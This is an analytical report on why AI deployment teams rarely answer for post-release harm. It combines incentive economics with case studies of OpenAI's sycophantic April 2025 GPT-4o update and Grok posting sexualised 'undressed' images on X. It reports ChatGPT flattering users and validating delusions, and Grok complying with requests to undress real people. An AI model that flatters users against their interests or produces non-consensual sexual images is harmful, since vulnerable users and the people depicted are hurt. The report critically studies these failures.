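# Who answers for harm after an AI release: incident accountability for deployment teams and the incentive to ship fast

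## Why the people who ship rarely bear the cost of what follows

Incident accountability, in a company that releases AI products, concerns who inside the company loses something when the release of a new or updated model goes wrong. The deployment team is the product managers, engineers and approvers who prepare and launch the release. An incident is an event after release in which the product harms someone or fails in a way that could have. Companies usually reward the deployment team for shipping and for how much people then use the product. Any harm comes later and falls mostly on users or strangers, so the team can benefit from a release that harms the public. Some companies and regulators have tried to reduce this mismatch by making the people who ship answer for later incidents. Whether this makes them more careful or only better at hiding problems depends largely on how the consequences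 reach them.

### From training to release

To update a chatbot with, say, 100 million users, researchers train the existing model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. They choose among several candidate versions largely by test scores, in subjects such as coding or mathematics, and by how often raters prefer the new answers to the old. The scores come back within days and are what the team can show for its work.

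Safety staff then test the candidate for dangerous or biased output. Some of them deliberately attack it to find out what they can make it do, which is called red teaming. Because their work succeeds when no harm occurs, they have few achievements to show for it.

The product team runs an A/B test to find out whether users like the new version. A small share of users get the update, and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's using engagement metrics, which measure how much people use the product (daily active users or time spent, for example). This method can detect small changes in common behaviour but often misses rare harm. If 1% of a product's 100 million users get the update, a harm that strikes one user in 100,000 will turn up about ten times, scattered among ordinary complaints. Once everybody has the new version, it will turn up about a thousand times. A two-week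 trial also won't show harm that builds over months of use, or harm to people who never use the product, such as the target of a scam written with its help.

Test scores, A/B results and the safety staff's findings go to a launch gate, a check that can stop a release before it reaches users. A product lead or an executive usually makes the decision. Unlike the test scores and A/B results, a safety finding is often just a worry, with no number attached. OpenAI made roughly this kind of decision before releasing its April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days.

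Engineers tend to release an update in stages, first trying it on a small part of the workload and watching for faults, which software companies call canarying. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping services running, lists the size and length of that trial among the usual points of tension between developers and reliability engineers. Google judges its product developers largely on how fast they deliver and its reliability engineers on how dependable the service is, so the developers have reason to push code out and the engineers have reason to resist. The two groups also have different information, since the developers know what went into the code and the engineers know how the live service behaves.

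Crashes show up in minutes, but bad medical advice or a user's growing dependence on the product may take months to surface, and then as a complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. By then the product manager may well have moved to another product. Outsiders see even less, because the company holds the conversation logs and the incident reports. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six American universities, and found that company research increasingly focused on the stages before release. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes issues in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical and financial settings. Since the university share is also low, commercial motive can't be the whole explanation, and lack of data is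 probably a large part of it.

### What people inside the companies report

Most of the evidence on how these rewards work inside companies comes from interviews with "responsible AI" staff, whose job is to catch unfair, unsafe or otherwise harmful behaviour in AI products. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked such practitioners at major companies which structures helped their work and which hindered it. Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that the ethics workers they studied had little formal authority. These workers relied on persuasion and personal standing in companies that put the product and its metrics first, and they often did so at high personal risk.

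*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is a later, much broader review that mostly agrees. It covers 161 studies of practitioners that had appeared by August 2025, and more than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Staff had to fit their evaluations into product teams' timetables, and leaders resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some things had improved. Several companies had made fairness testing routine, and a couple of recent studies found that some people's performance targets now included documentation for model evaluation, which kept them at a laborious task. That is a small sign that people do what counts towards their review, although documents are easy to count and other practitioners in the literature worry about box-ticking. Only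 two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so the literature provides much better evidence of what staff perceive than of what would happen if a company changed the rewards.

Engineers and ethicists tend to see product managers as the decision-makers. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another assumed that colleagues must already have approved the tool as responsible, given how many teams and how much bureaucracy come before a launch. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% named uncertainty about what responsibility means. Only 14% had done any red teaming. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely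 to have done expensive, collective work such as audits. Incentives had no statistically significant link with protecting data privacy, which one person can do alone.

These are correlations between self-reports, and only a fifth of the survey's respondents worked in information technology, so the figures describe product management in general better than they describe AI laboratories. The interviews are more informative. Product managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards set from above and thought the real decisions were made higher up. Smith and colleagues ask where the chain ends if engineers think product managers decide and product managers think their bosses do.

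Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described cultures that favour speed and measurable performance over ethical reflection, and the study attributes lapses to those pressures more than to indifference. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares cases at major AI organisations, also points to competition between companies as a source of the conflict between speed and ethics. If that is right, a company that slows its own teams puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't.

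### Why a reward for speed crowds out care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how paying for measurable work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A worker has several duties and limited attention, and the employer can measure one duty well and another hardly at all. Paying for the measurable duty makes time spent on it worth more to the worker, who then spends less time on the others. In the paper's example, a teacher paid by pupils' test scores drills the tested skills and neglects curiosity. Similarly, a factory worker on piece rates wears out the machine. Neither has to intend any harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a flat wage can therefore be better than a bonus tied to the part of the job that the employer can measure.

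Adding a bonus for the neglected duty, care in preventing incidents, is difficult because the measures of it are noisy. In one economic model of incentive pay, a contract's value to the worker is the expected pay minus the cost of effort and a charge for risk. With a single performance measure, that charge is ½rα²σ², where α is how strongly pay depends on the measure, σ² is how noisy the measure is, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. Serious incidents are rare, so counting them is a very noisy way to measure care. Careless teams usually avoid them, and careful teams sometimes have them anyway, so a large bonus based on the count would depend largely on luck.

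An employer can also weaken the reward for speed, or simply forbid certain actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that constraints substitute for incentives where performance is hard to assess, and a launch gate is such a constraint. They also favour dividing jobs so that one worker has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest, with exactly one person responsible for each task. A company with separate product and safety teams roughly follows this design. But the division works only to the extent that the tasks can be separated, and the two teams share a release date, so each extra month of safety testing delays the product team's launch by a month.

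There is a case for the opposite design, joint responsibility, in which the team that ships and the team that guards safety or reliability both bear the consequences of an incident. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, imagines two salespeople and two customers. Each customer needs both selling and aftercare, and the firm can observe only the total sales to each. If each salesperson has one customer, both will favour whichever task affects the sales figure more. If one does all the selling and the other all the aftercare, and the firm pays both on both customers' sales, it can set the reward for each task separately. For workers who don't mind risk, the gain from this arrangement is (γ − 1)²/(1 + γ²), where γ is one task's effect on the sales figure relative to that of another task worth the same to the firm. The gain is zero when γ is 1 and 0.2 when γ is 2. But each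 person's pay now depends on two noisy sales figures instead of one, which cancels the gain if workers dislike risk enough.

The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about motivation. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker on a flat salary still puts in some effort, while Corts assumes that workers put in none without a reward. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for safety staff, many of whom presumably chose the work out of conviction, but it is less clear which one fits a product manager with a launch date.

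Joint responsibility also invites free riding, which Holmstrom (1982) analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. When a group divides the result of its work, each member bears the full burden of his or her own effort but gets only a fraction of what it produces, so everyone does too little. The remedy is for someone to administer a scheme that does not "balance the budget", meaning that the individual rewards or penalties need not add up to the gain or loss. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, describe this remedy as making every member suffer whenever the team misses its target. A "shared" penalty is therefore weaker if the members split it than if each receives the whole of it. Even when each member receives the whole penalty, the scheme does not generally produce the best level of effort if the members dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard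 in risk-averse teams*.

Li and Schnedler also doubt that a manager would punish a failed team. The manager in their model can't see who did what and has qualms about blaming anyone who wasn't at fault. The manager therefore punishes nobody, and because the team members foresee this, none of them steps forward to make the project succeed. Naming one responsible person in advance solves the problem, but only if everybody else is safe from blame. Otherwise the manager could still blame anyone, and naming someone has no effect. The result is purely theoretical and depends on the manager having those qualms.

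The last difficulty is that nobody can lose more than they have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observed that a person with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will behave as if the liability were $30,000. The same applies to companies. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides whether to build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars in damage. An employee with a bonus and a job at stake reaches the limit at a much lower level of harm.

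### One launch in numbers

Suppose a team earns 10 for shipping on time, and a month's delay would cost the company at most 10. The delay would allow testing that cuts the chance of a serious incident from 8% to 3%. If such an incident would cost users 1,000, the delay lowers their expected loss from 80 to 30. This saving of 50 makes the delay worthwhile overall, but the team still ships on time because it would lose its 10 by waiting, and the whole saving would go to users.

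Now let the company penalise the team after an incident, and let investigators trace an incident to the team only half the time. Delay then lowers the team's expected penalty by 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of whatever the penalty is. To outweigh the bonus of 10, the penalty has to be more than 400, forty times what the team earns by being on time. If ten teams split a penalty of 1,000, each stands to lose 100 and expects to save only 2.5 by delaying. All ten ship, although the penalty matches the harm in full. (And this generously assumes that a delay by any one of them would buy the whole reduction in risk.)

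Small changes in the arrangement move the threshold a long way:

| Arrangement | Penalty needed before a team delays |
|---|---|
| One team pays, half of incidents traced | more than 400 |
| One team pays, every incident traced | more than 200 |
| Half traced, bonus for speed cut from 10 to 5 | more than 200 |
| Half traced, but a team that did the testing pays nothing | more than 250 |
| Half traced, and even odds that the team has moved on before the harm surfaces | more than 800 |
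| Half traced, ten teams split the penalty | more than 4,000 in total |

Better investigation strengthens the incentive here as much as doubling the penalty does, and so does a smaller reward for speed. Shavell distinguishes strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays, from negligence, under which only the careless pay. The row in which a tested release goes unpunished applies the negligence rule. A careful team still faces the remaining 3% risk under strict liability, but under negligence testing frees it from the entire 8%, which gives it a stronger incentive to test.

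The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when the team has little to lose. Suppose its members can lose at most 300 in total. Under strict liability, delay saves them at most 7.5, so no threatened penalty will make them wait. Under negligence, delay saves them up to 12, which is enough to make them wait. But negligence requires somebody to judge how much testing was enough, and a team can game that judgment by improving what the judge measures without improving what the measure stands for.

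Real teams also have to estimate risks like the 8% and 3% in this example. A team that believes another month would lower the risk by only one percentage point will ship unless the penalty exceeds 2,000. People who have worked on a release for months and want it out may be less likely than others to make a pessimistic estimate.

### Where a consequence can fall

After a release causes harm, a company can block the team's later releases. This takes away what the team wants, can happen within days, and doesn't require anyone to find a culprit. Google's error budget works this way, halting new releases once a service has used up its allowance of failure. The method works only for failures that engineers can count quickly, and it has little effect on someone who has already left for another product.

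Performance reviews can cover things that metrics miss, such as whether somebody raised a concern or ignored one. Promotions also depend on them, and Smith and colleagues' interviewees saw promotions as the source of the incentive to ship. But the reviewer is often a manager who also has launch targets and may be as reluctant to assign blame as the manager in Li and Schnedler's model.

Tying pay to later harm gives the people who ship an explicit financial stake, which can last for years after a release. Banks hold back part of a bonus for years (deferral) or demand it back after harm comes to light (clawback), so employees can't escape the penalty by changing jobs. Still, they can lose only as much as they were paid. A bonus that depends on a low number of incidents also gives people a reason not to report them.

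Unlike all of these, legal liability is something the company can't waive when a launch is urgent. Its weakness is that the liable party can lose only so much, and Shavell reviews possible remedies. Compulsory insurance works if insurers can observe how careful the insured are; if they can't, people may take less care than they would without insurance. Regulators can require safety measures directly if they know which ones to require. The threat of prison deters people who have no money to lose, but imprisonment is expensive for society. The law can also make employers pay for harm their employees do, which helps to the extent that employers have assets and can control their employees' conduct. An AI company held liable in this way would still have to delay its teams' releases, lower people's performance ratings or cut their pay. Otherwise, the lawsuit may have little effect on the deployment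 team.

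## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: test scores and usage outweighed the testers' doubts

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the new version flattered people too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

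There are two detailed accounts of how the update came to be released. OpenAI published its own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

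### How the training came to favour flattery

By the time of the review, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. Each update combines many small changes to the model's training. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

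For the April update, the engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not published how much weight it gave each reward signal, but an invented example shows how a small change in weighting can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the thumbs signal's share of the total, the candid answer gets 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one gets 0.5 + 0.4w. These scores are equal when w is 0.375, so raising w from 0.35 to 0.40 is enough to make the training favour flattery over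 candour.

OpenAI had already used people's preferences to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and the company trained the model on their choices. ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report on this method in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on it didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept training on their choices in later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them.

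### The launch decision

The engineers produced many candidate versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version that employees called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

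Whether users came back to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and became head of ChatGPT that year, had worked at consumer technology companies and wanted usage figures. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial, because until then the company had judged its work by whether its demonstrations impressed people.

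The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up ratings, so a good test result partly counted the same evidence twice.

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with questions on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet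 part of the launch process either.

The remaining check was what staff called the vibe check, in which experienced people talk to a candidate model and judge how it behaves. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

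Both accounts could be true if the team named the problem in the channel while the formal testing recorded only unease about tone. But they imply different remedies. If the testers had only a feeling, OpenAI mainly needed a better test, whereas if they had already identified the fault, it needed to give them more power over the launch. OpenAI had some interest in presenting the failure as a gap in its measurements. The employees who described the channel spoke months later, after the outcome was known, and some may have wanted to be seen as having been right.

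Accounts of the decision largely agree. OpenAI considered whether subjective doubts alone justified holding back an update with good test scores and A/B results, and launched it because the people who had tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the company's review, software developer Willison (2025) regards the decision as the biggest mistake of the episode. Neither OpenAI nor the Times says who made it, although The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, attributes it to management.

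OpenAI's decision to release the update was easier to defend at the time than it is in hindsight. If testers can block any release that feels wrong, they will sometimes block a good one, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had disliked updates that turned out to be harmless. The company also expected this update to be fairly subtle and could reverse it in about a day. But a short delay to investigate the testers' concerns would probably have done little harm, and reversing an update can't undo the effects of bad advice that someone has already followed.

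### The restored version was sycophantic too

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained right away. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. After watching early use for two days, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (standing instructions that steer its behaviour) late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

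The restored version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions. The review describes the restored model as having "more balanced responses", which may be fair in comparison with HH but omits Altman's criticism of GG.

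Signs of trouble had appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

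OpenAI withdrew HH quickly because its flattery annoyed users who recognised it. Users who believe the flattery are much less likely to complain, and may even write to the chief executive to thank him. A company that relies on user complaints is therefore likely to notice an irritating model but miss one that feeds delusions.

### What OpenAI promised

In the review, OpenAI undertook to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
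- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- improve its other tests and its A/B experiments;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

A shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and more guardrails for honesty.

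The first promise matters most because it allows a qualitative judgment to block a launch even when the test scores are good. But OpenAI did not say who could block a launch or what would happen to a team that launched over an objection. The best proof that OpenAI kept the promise would be an update that it held back because of the model's personality, even though users liked it in an A/B test. No such case appears to be public, although a company has little reason to announce one. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

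The evidence that the models improved is better. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found large improvements in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Better training could have produced these improvements without any change in who can stop a launch.

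In August 2025 OpenAI moved Model Behavior, the team of roughly 14 researchers that had objected to HH, into the much larger Post Training group, which improves models after their initial training. The team would now report to that group's head, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. The researchers might catch faults earlier if they work beside the people who choose the reward signals. But their manager now also answers for the models they criticise, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for separating measurable from unmeasurable work suggests that criticism may suffer.

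OpenAI retired GPT-4o itself on 13 February 2026. The official reason was declining use, and Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of another reason: officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. The model had been credited with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. If the Journal is right, OpenAI did eventually act on a concern about behaviour, but nearly ten months after HH, when few people still used the model.

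### The "Code Orange" of October 2025

The safer GPT-5 disappointed some users, who found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to the message, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that goal, so the memo's other goals may have concerned safety.

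The same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and the company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it seeks "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is reasonable for most users, such as a student who gets good explanations or an office worker who saves an hour a day, but the metric also rises when people return because they have become dependent on the chatbot.

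OpenAI had evidence of this problem from its own research. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a team with a target for daily use has a reason to keep its heaviest users, who are doing worst on average.

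The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red". Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* describes daily calls, temporary staff transfers and a possible delay to advertising, all to improve ChatGPT quickly. Altman wanted better personalisation, speed and reliability. The memo also mentioned the kind of user signals that had trained GPT-4o, according to the Journal report quoted by ziyunli. Seven months after the rollback, the company was again turning to users' preferences while in a hurry. Training on these signals need not produce another model like HH if other signals hold flattery in check and somebody tests for it.

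### How many people came to harm

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases came from news reporting, so the count is weak evidence of how common such crises are, and it can't show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

OpenAI's own estimate is much larger, but it counts users whose conversations showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. After the release of GPT-5, its safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found such signs in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Many of those people would have been ill anyway. Some mental health professionals still think that OpenAI understates the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone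 to delusional thinking.

These percentages allow a rough check on whether an A/B test could have revealed the harm. Suppose a new version raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.08%. With 100,000 people on each version, the company would expect 70 cases on the old version and 80 on the new one, but chance alone often produces a difference of 12. With a million people on each, it would expect 700 and 800 cases, a difference of 100, while chance typically produces a difference of about 39. A large test could have detected the change if somebody had been classifying conversations for signs of distress, but OpenAI was not doing this in the spring of 2025.

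### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The conversations began before HH was released publicly, so the four-day incident can't explain them. In August, Raine's parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the same day, OpenAI described safeguards it hoped to improve and wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse". It also acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations, and has since said it has made them more reliable.

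Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. The allegation concerns GPT-4o as a whole, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, so courts could decide these cases without ruling on the decision to launch HH. In December the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report the heirs' allegation that ChatGPT had intensified her son's delusions before a murder-suicide.

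San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought twelve of the California cases together on 3 February 2026 so that the courts could manage their common questions jointly. OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. The coordinated group had reached 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family in that report lost a 15-year-old son in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so the allegations now reach beyond that model. OpenAI considered another suit, over a murder-suicide, too similar to a state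 case, but a federal judge has refused to halt it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

A central dispute in the coordinated cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in a product. OpenAI's position has some support because courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out.

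Strict liability would make OpenAI's care in testing largely irrelevant, but in a negligence claim, missing tests and ignored warnings would be central evidence. Some of those warnings date back to 2020, when Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the company's technology about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

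Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without foundation that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them more engaged and dependent, and they use OpenAI's admissions about a separate incident with its AI agents. Companies may conclude that a frank review, like the one OpenAI published in May 2025, can be used as evidence against them.

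### Whether anyone at OpenAI bore a consequence

No public account reports that anyone at OpenAI lost pay, a promotion or a job because of HH. Turley was still leading ChatGPT in December 2025. Joanne Jang, who founded and led Model Behavior, left the team in the August reorganisation to start a research group at the company, and nothing suggests this was a penalty. In July 2025, Georgetown Law publicly asked who had been accountable for authorising the release. OpenAI's review names no one and uses "we" throughout.

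Willison compared the review to a good postmortem of a service outage. Software engineers often write postmortems without blaming individuals, so that people will be open about what went wrong, and OpenAI's review was unusually informative about its launch process. Some employees evidently cared about the problem without being threatened with punishment. After Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, presented the work on vulnerable users in June 2025, colleagues offered to help and told Heidecke how much it mattered.

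The lawsuits have put pressure on OpenAI and on Altman, whom the families in the coordinated cases sued personally. The court's order of February 2026 lists no product manager or engineer among the defendants. OpenAI has not announced that it has since changed the deployment team's reviews, bonuses or promotions to account for later harm.

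## Grok's sexualised images: a usage target set from the top and a very small safety team

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. Elon Musk ran the companies behind both. He bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022 and founded xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023. xAI acquired X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company acquired xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok and X therefore had the same owner when the incident happened, but the people who worried about Grok and the people who built it worked in different units.

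### The push for time spent

Most of the inside evidence comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in February 2026. It is based on company documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymous. Musk and the two companies did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

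In 2025 Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, which bothered Musk. After leaving a government post in May, he was constantly at xAI's offices and championed a new engagement metric in meeting after meeting. The metric, "user active seconds", measures how long people spend talking to Grok. An hour of flirting with the chatbot adds as much to it as 180 useful answers that take 20 seconds each.

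Weeks after Musk's arrival, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. Its instructions called for extreme jealousy and sexual talk, and the instructions for other companions included ways to revive a flagging conversation.

xAI also changed what it trained Grok on. It had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had relaxed this rule. One person who worked with the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. The same person had often seen requests to "undress" somebody since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one employee's recollection, but it suggests that the behaviour was visible inside xAI more than six months before it became a scandal.

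The usage target probably doesn't explain all of this. xAI had advertised Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and Musk wanted it to be edgier than its rivals. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report whether anybody's pay or performance review depended on user active seconds. But they describe a chief executive who kept asking about that number, and employees would hardly need a bonus tied to it to understand that it was a priority.

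### Warnings from another unit

Safety staff at X repeatedly told management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. OpenAI, by contrast, had recorded only its testers' unease about tone before its April 2025 update. X's staff also had reason to worry because X's filters mostly found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, and a picture that Grok had just edited would have no match. But the safety staff struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact.

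xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, sets that figure against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year. The comparison is striking but slightly misleading, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as the use of Grok to build cyberweapons. A few senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour held other key responsibilities for preventing widespread harm. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, for reasons that Siddiqui and colleagues don't give. That same month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, for anyone with an account.

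### What the counts included

On 31 December Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes), made the earliest estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexual. Bloomberg Law published the analysis in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, later published estimates for longer periods.

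| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women and children | about 3 million | 11,400 |

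The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images and also used AI to classify them. It counted images as sexual if they showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's result that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexual, which scales up to 3,002,712 of the full set.

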